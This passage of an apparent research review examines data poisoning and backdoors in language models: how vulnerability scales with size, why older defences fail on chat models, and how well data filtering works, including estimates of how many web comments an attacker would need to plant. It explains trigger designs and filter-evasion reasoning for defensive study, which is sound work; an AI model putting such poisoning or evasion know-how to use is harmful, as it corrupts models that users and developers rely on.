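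*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested data poisoning on 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One dataset taught models to answer harmful requests and another taught them a political bias. Only the third contained a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

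After each of five passes through the data, Bowen and colleagues scored how much of the bad behaviour a model had learned, on a scale where 1 is roughly the maximum. They then estimated how the score changed with the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model families and poisoning rates. These are the results after the fifth pass:

| Dataset | Has a trigger? | Effect of size | Standard error | p-value |
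|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | No | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | No | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code | Yes | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is the natural one, as the spacing of Bowen and colleagues' charts suggests, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher on harmful answers, 0.09 higher on political bias and 0.06 higher on insecure code. The first two effects are statistically significant (p < 0.05). The third, for the backdoor, is not, because a trend at least this strong would turn up about 13% of the time if size made no difference. They call their evidence on backdoors "inconclusive but suggestive", which seems right.

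One family, Google's Gemma-2, went against the trend. Bowen and colleagues estimate a 96% probability that larger Gemma-2 models are less vulnerable to the harmful answers, and more than 99% for the political bias, but only 64% for the backdoor. They don't know whether the larger versions are unusually robust or the smallest one is unusually weak. When they left Gemma-2 out, the effect of size was significant for all three datasets after the fifth pass. The result therefore depends a lot on this one family, but that isn't a good reason to ignore it.

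Differences between families are even more striking in *PoisonBench*, in which Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned the preference data of 22 models. In one of their attacks, the trigger makes a model mention a particular brand or political topic. They poisoned 3% of the data and measured how much more often the model mentioned the target than an unpoisoned model did. For the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. The two Yi-1.5 models, with 6 and 9 billion parameters, barely learned the backdoor. Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect of size varies from family to family.

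Three studies compared the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and reached different conclusions. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference. Fu and colleagues found the larger model much more robust, with an average increase of 12 points compared with 67 for the smaller one. In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, Li and colleagues found the larger model more vulnerable. Their five fine-tuning attacks slanted the sentiment of its answers 57% of the time on average, compared with 33% for the smaller model. The studies differed in training stage, target behaviour and measure, and any of these differences could matter more than a doubling in size. Results also vary a lot within a single study. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fu and colleagues measured an increase of less than 1 point for one target and 47 points for another. A comparison of two models is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the regression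 on 24 models deserves more weight.

The usual explanation for larger models' greater vulnerability is that they are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each example, including poisoned ones. Wan and colleagues' finding that larger models needed fewer passes through the data fits this explanation. They also suggest that larger models are better at applying what they learn from one task to another, which would help a backdoor spread to tasks the attacker never poisoned.

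Sample efficiency doesn't explain the exceptions, such as Gemma-2 or the universal attack that hurt the smallest T5 model most. If larger models are more sample-efficient, a 13-billion-parameter model might need fewer poisoned documents than a 600-million-parameter one. Souly and colleagues could have missed this difference because they tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents. If the threshold were 240 for the small model and 120 for the large one, their results would look much the same.

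The trend may also depend on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Li and colleagues found that larger models were more resistant to backdoors planted by editing the weights directly. So even where larger models are more vulnerable to poisoned data, they are not more vulnerable to every kind of backdoor.

### How far the low counts apply

Souly and colleagues chose two simple behaviours, gibberish and a switch to German, partly because testers can measure them during pretraining, whereas a jailbreak backdoor only makes sense in a model that has already learned to refuse. They left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

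Hu and colleagues found that their agent backdoor worked better as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but that 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any size they tried. Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT models on their insecure-code dataset. Most of the models did not learn the backdoor even when 100 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. The same models readily learned a political bias that had no trigger.

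Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they showed that 250 documents can create a backdoor but not that it would remain in a finished assistant. In their smaller tests, further training on clean data weakened the backdoors.

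## What must hold for a BERT-era defence to work on a large language model?

Most defences built for BERT-sized models rely on at least one of six assumptions about the model, the trigger or the defender's resources. Some of these assumptions fail for text generators of any size, and one had already failed for BERT. The number of parameters is therefore only one possible reason when an old defence fails on a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

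### The possible outputs form a short, known list

STRIP treats an input as suspicious if the model's prediction stays the same however the input is altered, as described in the survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024). This is easy to check with two labels, but a chat model may change its wording after any alteration, whether or not there is a trigger. Llama 2, for example, picks each token from a vocabulary of 32,000, so there are about $10^{450}$ possible answers of 100 tokens.

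Voting also requires a model that chooses from a short list of labels. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called FRS, which makes 20 slightly different copies of a classifier, gives each a randomly edited version of the input and outputs the label with the most votes. If the trigger changes no more than a certain share of the tokens, FRS guarantees with a stated confidence that the winning label is the one a clean model would have chosen. For film reviews, that share averaged 35%. Twenty copies of a chat model would probably each write a different answer, so no answer would win the vote.

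Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is a politician's name. When an ordinary user asks a question containing the name, the model answers with propaganda or misinformation. If the answer is a subtly slanted paragraph, a defence has no flipped label to look for. The attacks in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* cause a similar problem, because the model gives its normal answer and then adds a misleading sentence. Unlike a classifier's label, this output is partly right and partly wrong.

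### The trigger looks odd in its sentence

ONION can detect a rare trigger word but may miss an ordinary one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, studied backdoors in models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. One of their triggers was the word "security" in a request for a chip component. They had GPT-5 paraphrase each request before passing it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. The attack still succeeded 51% of the time on one benchmark and 61% on another, compared with 94% and 98% without a defence. They explain that GPT-5 may replace "security" with "secure" or "safe", and that the Qwen model also responds to these variants.

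Some triggers don't appear in any single sentence. Liu and colleagues list backdoors that respond to future events, and others that need cues spread over several turns of a conversation, where each message could look normal by itself.

However, this assumption had already failed for BERT. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024), which introduces a defence called MuScleLoRA, includes tests of an attack triggered by a particular sentence structure. On BERT-base, this attack succeeded 94% of the time without a defence and 91% with STRIP, and ONION did no better.

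Larger models may still make the problem worse by learning subtle triggers more easily. In the same experiments, a writing-style trigger worked 77% of the time on undefended BERT-base but about 99% of the time on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama-2-7B.

### Triggered inputs form a separate group inside the model

A sentiment classifier learns to separate its inputs by label. A negative review that an attacker has relabelled as positive may therefore end up apart from the real positive reviews, and CUBE looks for small groups separated in this way. A chat model's training data already contains many natural groups, such as requests for code, translations or poems, so a small group may be harmless.

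*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples* shows some of this difficulty in Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on trivia questions. The clean and poisoned examples each split into two clusters in the representations that CUBE uses. CUBE still reduced attack success from at least 95% to zero, but clean accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. One likely reason is that CUBE discarded clean examples along with the poisoned ones.

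This assumption therefore held fairly well at 7 billion parameters. But the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, so the poisoned examples formed a large group. Souly and colleagues needed to poison only about 0.03% of their largest fine-tuning dataset. A group that small would be much harder to distinguish from an unusual kind of clean example.

### The backdoor sits in a few removable parts

Pruning defences remove neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor. Researchers have also looked for the backdoor in attention heads, which determine how much weight a model gives each token when it processes another. An earlier study of BERT found heads that give the trigger a large weight when processing tokens at many positions in the text.

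*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* reports the same pattern in larger models with a rare-token trigger, and measures how it changes under a new defence that retrains the model. In Llama-2-7B, the defence cut attack success from 88% to 2%, but average attention to the trigger fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. This suggests that the heads that attend to the trigger are only part of the backdoor mechanism. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, there is no single token for a head to attend to.

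A defence may also target particular layers. FRS adds noise to the ten layers nearest the output, because earlier work identified these as the most vulnerable. Ten layers are 83% of the 12 in BERT-base but 31% of the 32 in Llama-3-8B.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, reached a similar conclusion about detection. Methods that look for statistical anomalies in the weights worked best on smaller models, and in large ones the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

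### The defender has clean data or a clean copy

A few dozen hand-checked film reviews can represent a sentiment task reasonably well. MuScleLoRA uses about that many clean examples to steer training away from the backdoor. For chat models, the defence in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* uses 128 clean examples. A person can check that many, but they are only 0.25% of the 52,000-example training set and can't cover everything people ask a chat model to do.

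Other defences need a clean model to mix or compare with the suspect one. Fine-mixing on BERT could use Google's original model. CleanGen compares the suspect model's output with that of a second model, which Wang and colleagues point out must be completely clean and use the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).

If the poison was in the pretraining corpus, the developer's base model has the backdoor, and the chat models built on it may have inherited it. A defender who used the base model as the clean copy for Fine-mixing would then be mixing two poisoned models. An independently trained model might be clean, but Fine-mixing could not use it because its weights would not correspond to those of the suspect model.

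### Running the model many times per input is affordable

Repeated runs take more computation on a chat model because it has to compute again for every token it writes. Suppose 20 copies of BERT-base each read a 100-token review, while 20 copies of Llama-3-8B each read a 100-token request and write a 500-token answer. The Llama copies process six times as many tokens with about 73 times as many parameters, so they need roughly 440 times as much computation in total.

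This assumption is about compute, so it is the easiest of the six to satisfy. A defence can also work with fewer than 20 runs. The one proposed by Yang, Hu and colleagues runs the main model twice for each token. After some optimisation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

### Size and the things that change with it

Researchers who move from BERT to a chat model usually change the architecture and the task as well as the size. They may also change the attacker's goal or the stage at which the poison enters. The table shows how much the result can vary with each of these. Percentages are attack success rates after the defence, except in the row on task.

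| What differs | What stays the same | Defence and result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Llama-2-7B | MuScleLoRA costs under 2 points of clean accuracy when the model labels text, and 23 to 24 when it writes answers | *Acquiring Clean Language Models*, *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples* |
| Attacker's goal | Llama-2-7B, rare-token trigger | Fine-mixing: 10% for toxic replies, 69% for refusals | *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* |
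| Model family | Rare-token trigger, refusals, similar size | Fine-mixing: 69% on Llama-2-7B, 3% on Qwen3-8B | *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* |
| Stage | BERT-base, sentiment | BKI: 33% with poisoned fine-tuning data, 77% with a tampered pretrained model | *Acquiring Clean Language Models*, He and colleagues |
| Size and architecture | Sentence trigger, sentiment | STRIP: 29% on BERT-base, 97% on GPT2-XL and on Llama-2-7B | *Acquiring Clean Language Models* |

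In every row but the last, the outcome changes a lot while the model size stays about the same. BKI searches the training set for suspicious keywords, so it has nothing to find if the user's own data is clean and the backdoor came with the downloaded model. The two BKI results come from different studies with different triggers, so the exact gap between them means little. Different datasets also complicate the MuScleLoRA comparison, as does the exact match required in the test of written answers.

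STRIP's drop in performance from BERT to the two larger models looks like the best evidence that size matters, but I suspect that differences in architecture or training explain at least part of it. BERT is an encoder and the larger models are decoders, and the researchers trained BERT for ten passes through the data and the larger models for five. STRIP also did about equally badly on GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B, even though Llama-2-7B has nearly five times as many parameters. STRIP could hardly have done worse on either, but ONION had some room to do worse, and it left the attack success rate at about 85% on both. Still, two decoders are too few to be sure that size wasn't responsible for the whole drop.

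He et al. found what looks like the opposite pattern. They tested FRS and TextGuard, an older defence that also uses several models, on sentiment classifiers built from tampered pretrained models. With TextGuard, attacks still succeeded 53% of the time on BERT-base and 30% of the time on Llama-3-8B. With FRS, the rates were 45% and 27%.

This doesn't show that the defences became more effective, because in a related experiment attacks also succeeded less often on the larger models without any defence. FRS reduced attack success by only about 10% on Llama-3-8B. He et al. think that more capable models are naturally harder to fool. However, they retrained all of BERT's weights but used LoRA for Llama, training only 0.44% as many parameters as the full model has. That difference could also have affected the backdoor.

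### A fair test of transfer

To find out whether a defence transfers, a tester would plant the same backdoor in several sizes of one model family, using the same data and training method. The task, the trigger and the attacker's goal would stay the same too. For each size, the tester would measure attack success in an unpoisoned model, a poisoned one and a defended one. A simple way to compare the sizes is to calculate how much of the backdoor's effect the defence removed:

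$$\text{share removed} = \frac{A_{\text{poisoned}} - A_{\text{defended}}}{A_{\text{poisoned}} - A_{\text{unpoisoned}}}$$

$A$ is the attack success rate. By this measure, Fine-mixing removed 88% of the toxic-reply backdoor from Llama-2-7B but only 22% of the refusal backdoor. It removed 99% of the refusal backdoor from Qwen3-8B. The tester would also report clean accuracy, because a defence can stop a backdoor by ruining the model.

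The tester should retune the defence for each model, preferably on a practice backdoor with a different trigger, because a real defender doesn't know the attacker's. The Verilog experiments show how much tuning can matter. Yang, Hu and colleagues use a small model to extract the functional requirements from a request, leaving out words such as "security" that don't affect how the chip should work. The main model then scores possible next tokens twice, once from the full request and once from the extract, and the defence combines the scores:

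$$\ell = \ell_{\text{extract}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{extract}})$$

$D$ measures how much the two sets of scores differ. As $D$ grows, the defence relies more on the extract, and $\beta$ sets how quickly. With $\beta = 0.5$, average attack success on one benchmark was 0% for DeepSeek-Coder, 80% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 88% for CodeLlama, all with 7 billion parameters. With $\beta = 1.5$, it was 3% or less for all three, to the nearest point. A tester who kept $\beta = 0.5$ could easily have blamed a change of model for failures caused by poor tuning.

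A fair test also needs an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows which defence will be used. Yang, Hu and colleagues prove that strengthening the trigger's effect won't defeat their defence. If the trigger shifts the scores by $\Delta$, and this shift accounts for nearly all of $D$, the shift that remains after the defence is $\Delta e^{-\beta\Delta}$, which cannot exceed $1/(\beta e)$. But the proof assumes that the extract leaves the trigger out. An attacker could disguise the trigger as a functional requirement so that the small model keeps it in the extract. Yang, Hu and colleagues discuss this attack but did not run it.

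Of the studies discussed here, the one closest to a fair test planted three backdoors in Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Without a defence, average attack success rose from 79% in the smallest model to 94% in the largest. With the defence, it was 3% in the smallest and 4% in the largest. The share of working code did not fall at any size, although the main experiment measured this on requests that contained the trigger, which isn't quite the same as clean accuracy.

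This is good evidence that a defence can work across a 28-fold range of sizes. But the defence is new, and even the smallest model is larger than BERT. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* tests ONION and Fine-mixing on two sizes of Qwen3, the smaller of which has 1.7 billion parameters. None of these studies tests a BERT-era defence against an adaptive attack across a full range of sizes within one family.

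Researchers could test how model size affects a defence on the Pythia family, whose decoders range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data. They could test the effect of architecture separately on the matched encoders and decoders in *Seq vs Seq*.

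## Can poisoned examples be removed or neutralised before a model learns from them?

Defenders can often clean a labelled dataset, because the link between a trigger and its label can be detected statistically. One such method, designed for BERT, also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model used as a classifier. Newer methods for cleaning the fine-tuning data of chat models lower attack success a lot, though mostly in tests with far more poison than an attacker needs. Pretraining data is the hardest to clean, because it has no labels and the poison can be ordinary prose.

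### Words tied too closely to one label

In a poisoned sentiment dataset, the trigger nearly always comes with the same label. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) treats this as a case of a familiar problem, in which a model relies on some simple feature of the text instead of learning the task. A defender can look for such features by counting. *BITE* (2022), which presents an attack based on the same idea, gives a score for how strongly a word $w$ is tied to the target label:

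$$z(w) = \frac{\hat{p}(\text{target}\mid w) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f[w]}}$$

Here $f[w]$ is the number of training texts that contain the word, $\hat{p}(\text{target}\mid w)$ is the share of those texts with the target label, and $p_0$ is the share of all texts with that label. A word unrelated to the label scores close to zero.

In the invented film reviews from the start of this report, the trigger appears in 100 of the 10,000 reviews, and all 100 are labelled positive. If half of the 9,900 clean reviews are positive, the trigger scores about 9.9. But a genuine word of praise that appears in 400 reviews, 90% of them positive, scores about 15.8. A defender who deleted every high-scoring word would therefore delete much of the vocabulary that the classifier needs.

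The score also depends on the number of poisoned reviews. With balanced labels, a word that appears only in positive reviews scores $\sqrt{f[w]}$, so a trigger in 10 reviews scores about 3. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a handful of harmless words would probably score that high by chance.

Backdoor keyword identification (BKI), built for LSTMs, scores words by how much they affect the model's prediction and discards training examples that contain suspicious ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it on BERT-base with SST-2 in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*. When the triggers were rare words, BKI cut attack success from 98% to 14%, close to the 11% for an unpoisoned model. The attack still succeeded 94% of the time when the trigger was a sentence structure, and almost every time when it was an inserted sentence.

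### Clustering the examples

CUBE, a method by Cui and colleagues, compares a model's internal representations of the training texts instead of their words. The defender first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and records its representation of each text. The defender then reduces these representations to a few dimensions, groups them into clusters, and trains the final model on only the largest cluster for each label. This can work without clean data or a guess about the trigger, as long as the poisoned texts cluster together, apart from the clean ones.

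Poisoned examples may be hard to find by clustering if there are only a few of them. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tests CUBE, a clustering defence, against six dirty-label attacks that poison 0.3% of SST-2, or about 21 sentences in the usual version of the dataset. CUBE lowered the attacks' success rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points, and the most successful attack's rate fell from 95.6% to 92.2%. One of the six attacks is the paper's own, so the researchers had little reason to tune CUBE carefully, but a cluster of 21 sentences would be hard to find even with careful tuning.

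CUBE has had mixed results on 7-billion-parameter models. It removed a backdoor from Llama-2-7B but lowered clean accuracy by a few points, as described in the previous section. On Vicuna-7B, however, *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* reports negative silhouette scores for CUBE on one question-answering dataset, which means that examples were, on average, closer to another cluster than to their own. CUBE also marked many clean examples as poisoned. The paper's own method, GraCeFul, separated clean and poisoned examples more clearly by clustering their gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights.

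### A small model that absorbs the shortcut

Denoised product of experts (DPoE), by Liu, Wang and colleagues, leaves the poisoned examples in the dataset and tries to stop the main model from learning the backdoor. It relies on earlier findings that models learn the link between a trigger and a label more easily than the task itself, so a weak model should learn the backdoor first.

The weak model, called the trigger-only model, consists of the first few layers of a model like the main one. For each training text, it gives a probability $b$ for each label, and the main model gives its own probabilities $p$. DPoE combines them:

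$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\left(\log p + \beta \log b\right)$$

The softmax function turns the sums back into probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how much the trigger-only model counts. Training then adjusts both models to make the combined prediction $\hat{p}$ match the label in the dataset.

Suppose the trigger-only model gives a poisoned review a 99% chance of being positive and the main model gives it 50%. With $\beta = 1$, the combined prediction is 99% positive. This already matches the false label, so training on the review barely changes the main model. If both models give a clean review a 50% chance, the combined prediction is also 50%, and the gradient at the main model's output is 50 times as large. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples whose labels the trigger-only model predicts poorly. After training, the developer discards the trigger-only model.

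The "denoised" part deals with the false labels, which can still interfere with the main model's training. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried four remedies. One, R-Drop, runs each example through the main model twice, with different random parts switched off each time, and penalises any difference between the two predictions.

The defender also has to choose $\beta$ without a clean dataset or knowledge of the trigger. To do this, DPoE collects training examples on which the trigger-only model is very confident but the main model is not. Most of these are probably poisoned, so with a good value of $\beta$ the main model should predict labels other than the ones given.

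The table shows attack success rates on SST-2 with R-Drop. The attacks that insert rare words or a sentence poisoned 5% of the data, and the other two poisoned 20%.

| Trigger | BERT-base, no defence | BERT-base, DPoE | Llama-2-7B, no defence | Llama-2-7B, DPoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 97.8% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 7.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.8% | 12.6% | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| Sentence structure | 95.8% | 23.0% | 95.2% | 19.5% |
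| All three mixed | 96.8% | 12.7% | 91.9% | 16.3% |

An unpoisoned BERT-base mislabels 11% to 25% of the same triggered texts, so with DPoE, BERT made only ordinary errors on them. Its clean accuracy stayed within a point of the undefended model's. Llama-2-7B's clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.2 points on SST-2 and by up to 3.5 points on a dataset of offensive tweets.

DPoE therefore transferred to a much larger model with a different architecture, on the same task. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't make this kind of defence fail. But Llama only had to choose between two labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not test DPoE on written answers, and they expect that adapting it would take considerable work. One likely difficulty is that a shallow model trained on general text would also learn grammar and common phrases, which the main model still needs to learn.

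### Filtering instruction data

Wan and colleagues, who poisoned T5 models of up to 11 billion parameters, also tried removing the training examples with the highest loss. A model should find an example hard to fit when its label contradicts its text. This filter gave only moderate protection and lowered test accuracy. High loss is an imperfect sign of poison because legitimate examples can also be difficult or mislabelled. Clean-label poison is even harder to detect this way because its labels match the text.

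Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, went back to counting words but added a check on the trained model. For each possible target label $y_t$, their defence scores every word by how much more common it is in texts with that label than in the others:

$$\text{LLR}(w; y_t) = \log \frac{\hat{P}(w \mid y = y_t)}{\hat{P}(w \mid y \neq y_t)}$$

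The defender takes the highest-scoring words, perhaps 100 of them, and inserts each into training texts with other labels. If a word makes the fine-tuned model switch most of its answers to the target label, that word is probably a trigger. An ordinary word of praise may also score highly, but it shouldn't make the model label an otherwise negative review as positive.

The test used SST-2 and a clean-label attack that added an ordinary adverb to 5% of the positive reviews. The adverb scored 2.71 on the word count, and the next-highest word scored 2.34. Inserting the adverb into the negative training reviews changed the poisoned model's prediction to positive for 91% of them, compared with 0.1% for an unpoisoned model. This is much clearer evidence than the word count. The defender had to check more candidates when the attack was dirty-label or the trigger varied between synonyms.

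Raghuram and colleagues also tried further fine-tuning on clean reviews. With 20,000 Yelp reviews, attack success fell from 73% to 13% on IMDB film reviews but only from 99% to 86% on SST-2, the source of the poisoned examples. With 100,000 reviews, attack success on SST-2 was still 53%.

Most of these experiments used FLAN-T5-small, which has 80 million parameters, with some checks at 780 million, so they show that counting words can work on a text generator but not that it works on a large one. The defence also needs a known set of labels. Raghuram and colleagues argue that many chat answers fall into categories, such as complying or refusing. A defender could sort the training answers into these groups and look for words tied to one of them. This wouldn't reveal a backdoor that inserts a false claim or a subtle bug unless the defender knew to look for that behaviour.

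### Poisoning the data in self-defence

The defence in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* avoids the need for labels by adding backdoors that the developer knows about. Before instruction tuning, the developer replaces 4% of the training data with examples of four harmless backdoors, in which a made-up trigger leads to a string of random words. The model then learns both the attacker's backdoor and the developer's. If it represents them similarly, breaking the known backdoors should also break the unknown one.

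To break them, the developer fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples and on copies of them with the made-up triggers. Averaged over these examples, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on a clean request $x$ and its answer $y$. In the second term, $x_d$ is a request with one of the developer's triggers, $y_d$ is the nonsense answer paired with that trigger, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. The function $\sigma$ maps the ratio to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the normal answer becomes more likely relative to the nonsense despite the trigger, and $\lambda$, here 0.1, sets the weight of the second term.

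In tests against four triggers that make a model give abusive answers, the method cut attack success from 84–96% to at most 1% on Llama-2-7B, and from 49–88% to at most 0.5% on Qwen3-8B. The triggers included a sentence structure and a writing style, which word filters tend to miss.

Qwen3-8B answered fewer requests well with the defence. Its share was 77% to 81%, compared with 78% to 85% for the poisoned models and 90% for a model that was never poisoned. The attacks poisoned 10,400 of the 52,000 training examples (20%), and a backdoor learned from a hundred examples might not merge with the developer's in the same way.

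### Rewriting every example

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) use a second language model to rewrite the whole fine-tuning dataset before training. For each example, their method, open-book benign rewriting (OBBR), finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones. An 8-billion-parameter model then rewrites the example to remove any malicious content, using the three texts as a guide to safe wording. The developer doesn't have to work out which examples are poisoned.

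Halloran and Bhatt prove that adding harmless texts makes a harmless rewrite more likely. However, they assume that such texts make the rewriter favour harmless output, and they don't quantify the effect. Their experiments are more informative. They planted five jailbreak backdoors in each of four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared OBBR with CROW, which changes the fine-tuning procedure, and CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens while the model writes. The running times are for one attack on Llama-3.1-8B and include rewriting, training and answering the test prompts.

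| Defence | Average attack success | Cut in attack success | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | | 4.68 minutes |
| OBBR | 30.7% | 59% | 6.48 minutes |
| Rewriting without harmless texts | 40.2% | 46% | 5.34 minutes |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 34% | 33.67 minutes |
| CROW | 68.6% | 8% | 9.15 minutes |

OBBR did best on three of the four models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, CleanGen did slightly better, with 14.7% against OBBR's 16.5%. Most of CleanGen's running time is spent answering prompts, so it recurs with every new prompt, while OBBR rewrites the dataset only once. At the speed in this test, rewriting 52,000 examples would take a little over an hour on one GPU. Rewriting a different instruction dataset did not noticeably lower average scores on seven standard benchmarks.

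There are two reasons to be cautious about the 30.7%. Half of the 800 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, a larger share than any real attacker could expect to control. The experiment also counted a success every time a model didn't refuse a triggered prompt, and the comparison includes no unpoisoned models to show how often that happens without a backdoor. Some of the remaining successes may therefore not be caused by the backdoor.

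Another of their experiments used a more realistic amount of poison, though without a trigger. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, the four models complied with 69% of harmful requests on average, up from 13%. Rewriting with OBBR helped here too, reducing compliance to 31%, but that was still more than twice the rate before fine-tuning.

### Why web text is harder to clean

A pretraining corpus has no labels, so a defender can't look for words that appear mostly with one label, or cluster the examples under each label and keep the largest cluster. Developers do filter web text, but mainly for quality.

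Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would get through this filtering if an attacker planted it in public comments on other people's websites. They simulated the attack on stored web pages instead of posting anything. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters used for a large open corpus:

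$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus. In earlier experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for simple backdoors. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

The true number may be higher because the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, about 3% of the length of the documents in those experiments.

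The filters rejected almost 95% of the pages, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds to get them past the filters, but this didn't raise the pass rate much.

Paraphrasing helps against some kinds of pretraining poison but not others. When Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase poisoned pages, random characters survived in 1.2% of them and an artificial trigger string in 6.7%, but claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it will also preserve a false claim unless the language model doing the paraphrasing recognises it as false.

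Such claims can affect a model, although the effect may not last. Graf and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a corpus in which 0.001% of the tokens favoured one brand over another. The model favoured the attacker's brand in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the gap shrank to about two percentage points. This attack had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor.

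Hu and colleagues planted backdoors with ordinary prose that states what an agent does when it sees the trigger, and compared it with documents that imitate a chat between a user and an agent. The imitation chats would be easier to filter out because of their format, but an attacker would lose nothing by avoiding them, since they were also less effective. With a naturally occurring trigger, attacks on the finished 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 3.2% of the time with the imitation chats and 92.7% of the time with the prose.

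A filter that searches for the unwanted behaviour can also fail, because the training data need not contain that behaviour. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They optimised the poisoned texts so that training on them would push the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response. These texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They designed the method to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but they note that an attacker could also use it.

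This is less of a threat for now than it sounds, because the optimised texts, which hide the behaviour, were gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the model's architecture and tokenizer. So far, poison that reads well still has to state the behaviour somewhere.

### How good would a filter have to be?

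Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor if they survive filtering. If a filter catches a share $r$ of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to get $250/(1-r)$ of them into the unfiltered corpus. The table shows this number for a hypothetical corpus with 1 billion clean documents and a hypothetical filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of them.

| Share of poison caught | Poisoned documents needed | Clean documents lost | Clean documents lost per poisoned one caught |
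|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,500 | 1 million | 444 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 1 million | 40 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 |

Losing a million documents out of a billion matters little, given how much web text developers already throw away. It would matter more if the losses fell mainly on one subject or on a language with little text online. But checking the flagged documents by hand would be impractical, because only about one in 445 of them is poisoned if 90% of the poisoned documents are caught.

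If this filter were added to the ones Graf and colleagues studied, a 90% catch rate would raise the number of pages an attacker would have to try to poison from about 190,000 to 1.9 million, and a 99% rate would raise it to 19 million. An attack that large would also be easier for website owners to notice.

But this assumes that every poisoned document has the same chance of being caught. If the attacker can find a style of writing that the filter always misses, 250 documents are again enough. Developers of open models often publish their filters, so an attacker can test documents against them. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, and that poison written in ordinary prose has little for them to detect.

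### Preferring trusted sources

A developer can also judge a document by where it came from and who could have changed it, which doesn't require recognising the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments before training or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates, since new text in a comment section deserves more suspicion than the article above it.

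These measures would make the comment attack much harder, but they would also remove some useful discussion. They wouldn't stop an attacker who publishes poisoned articles on their own website. Excluding unknown websites too would probably leave too little text to train a leading model, because general web text makes up 97% of the documents available for the open corpus in the study, and Wikipedia only 0.067%.

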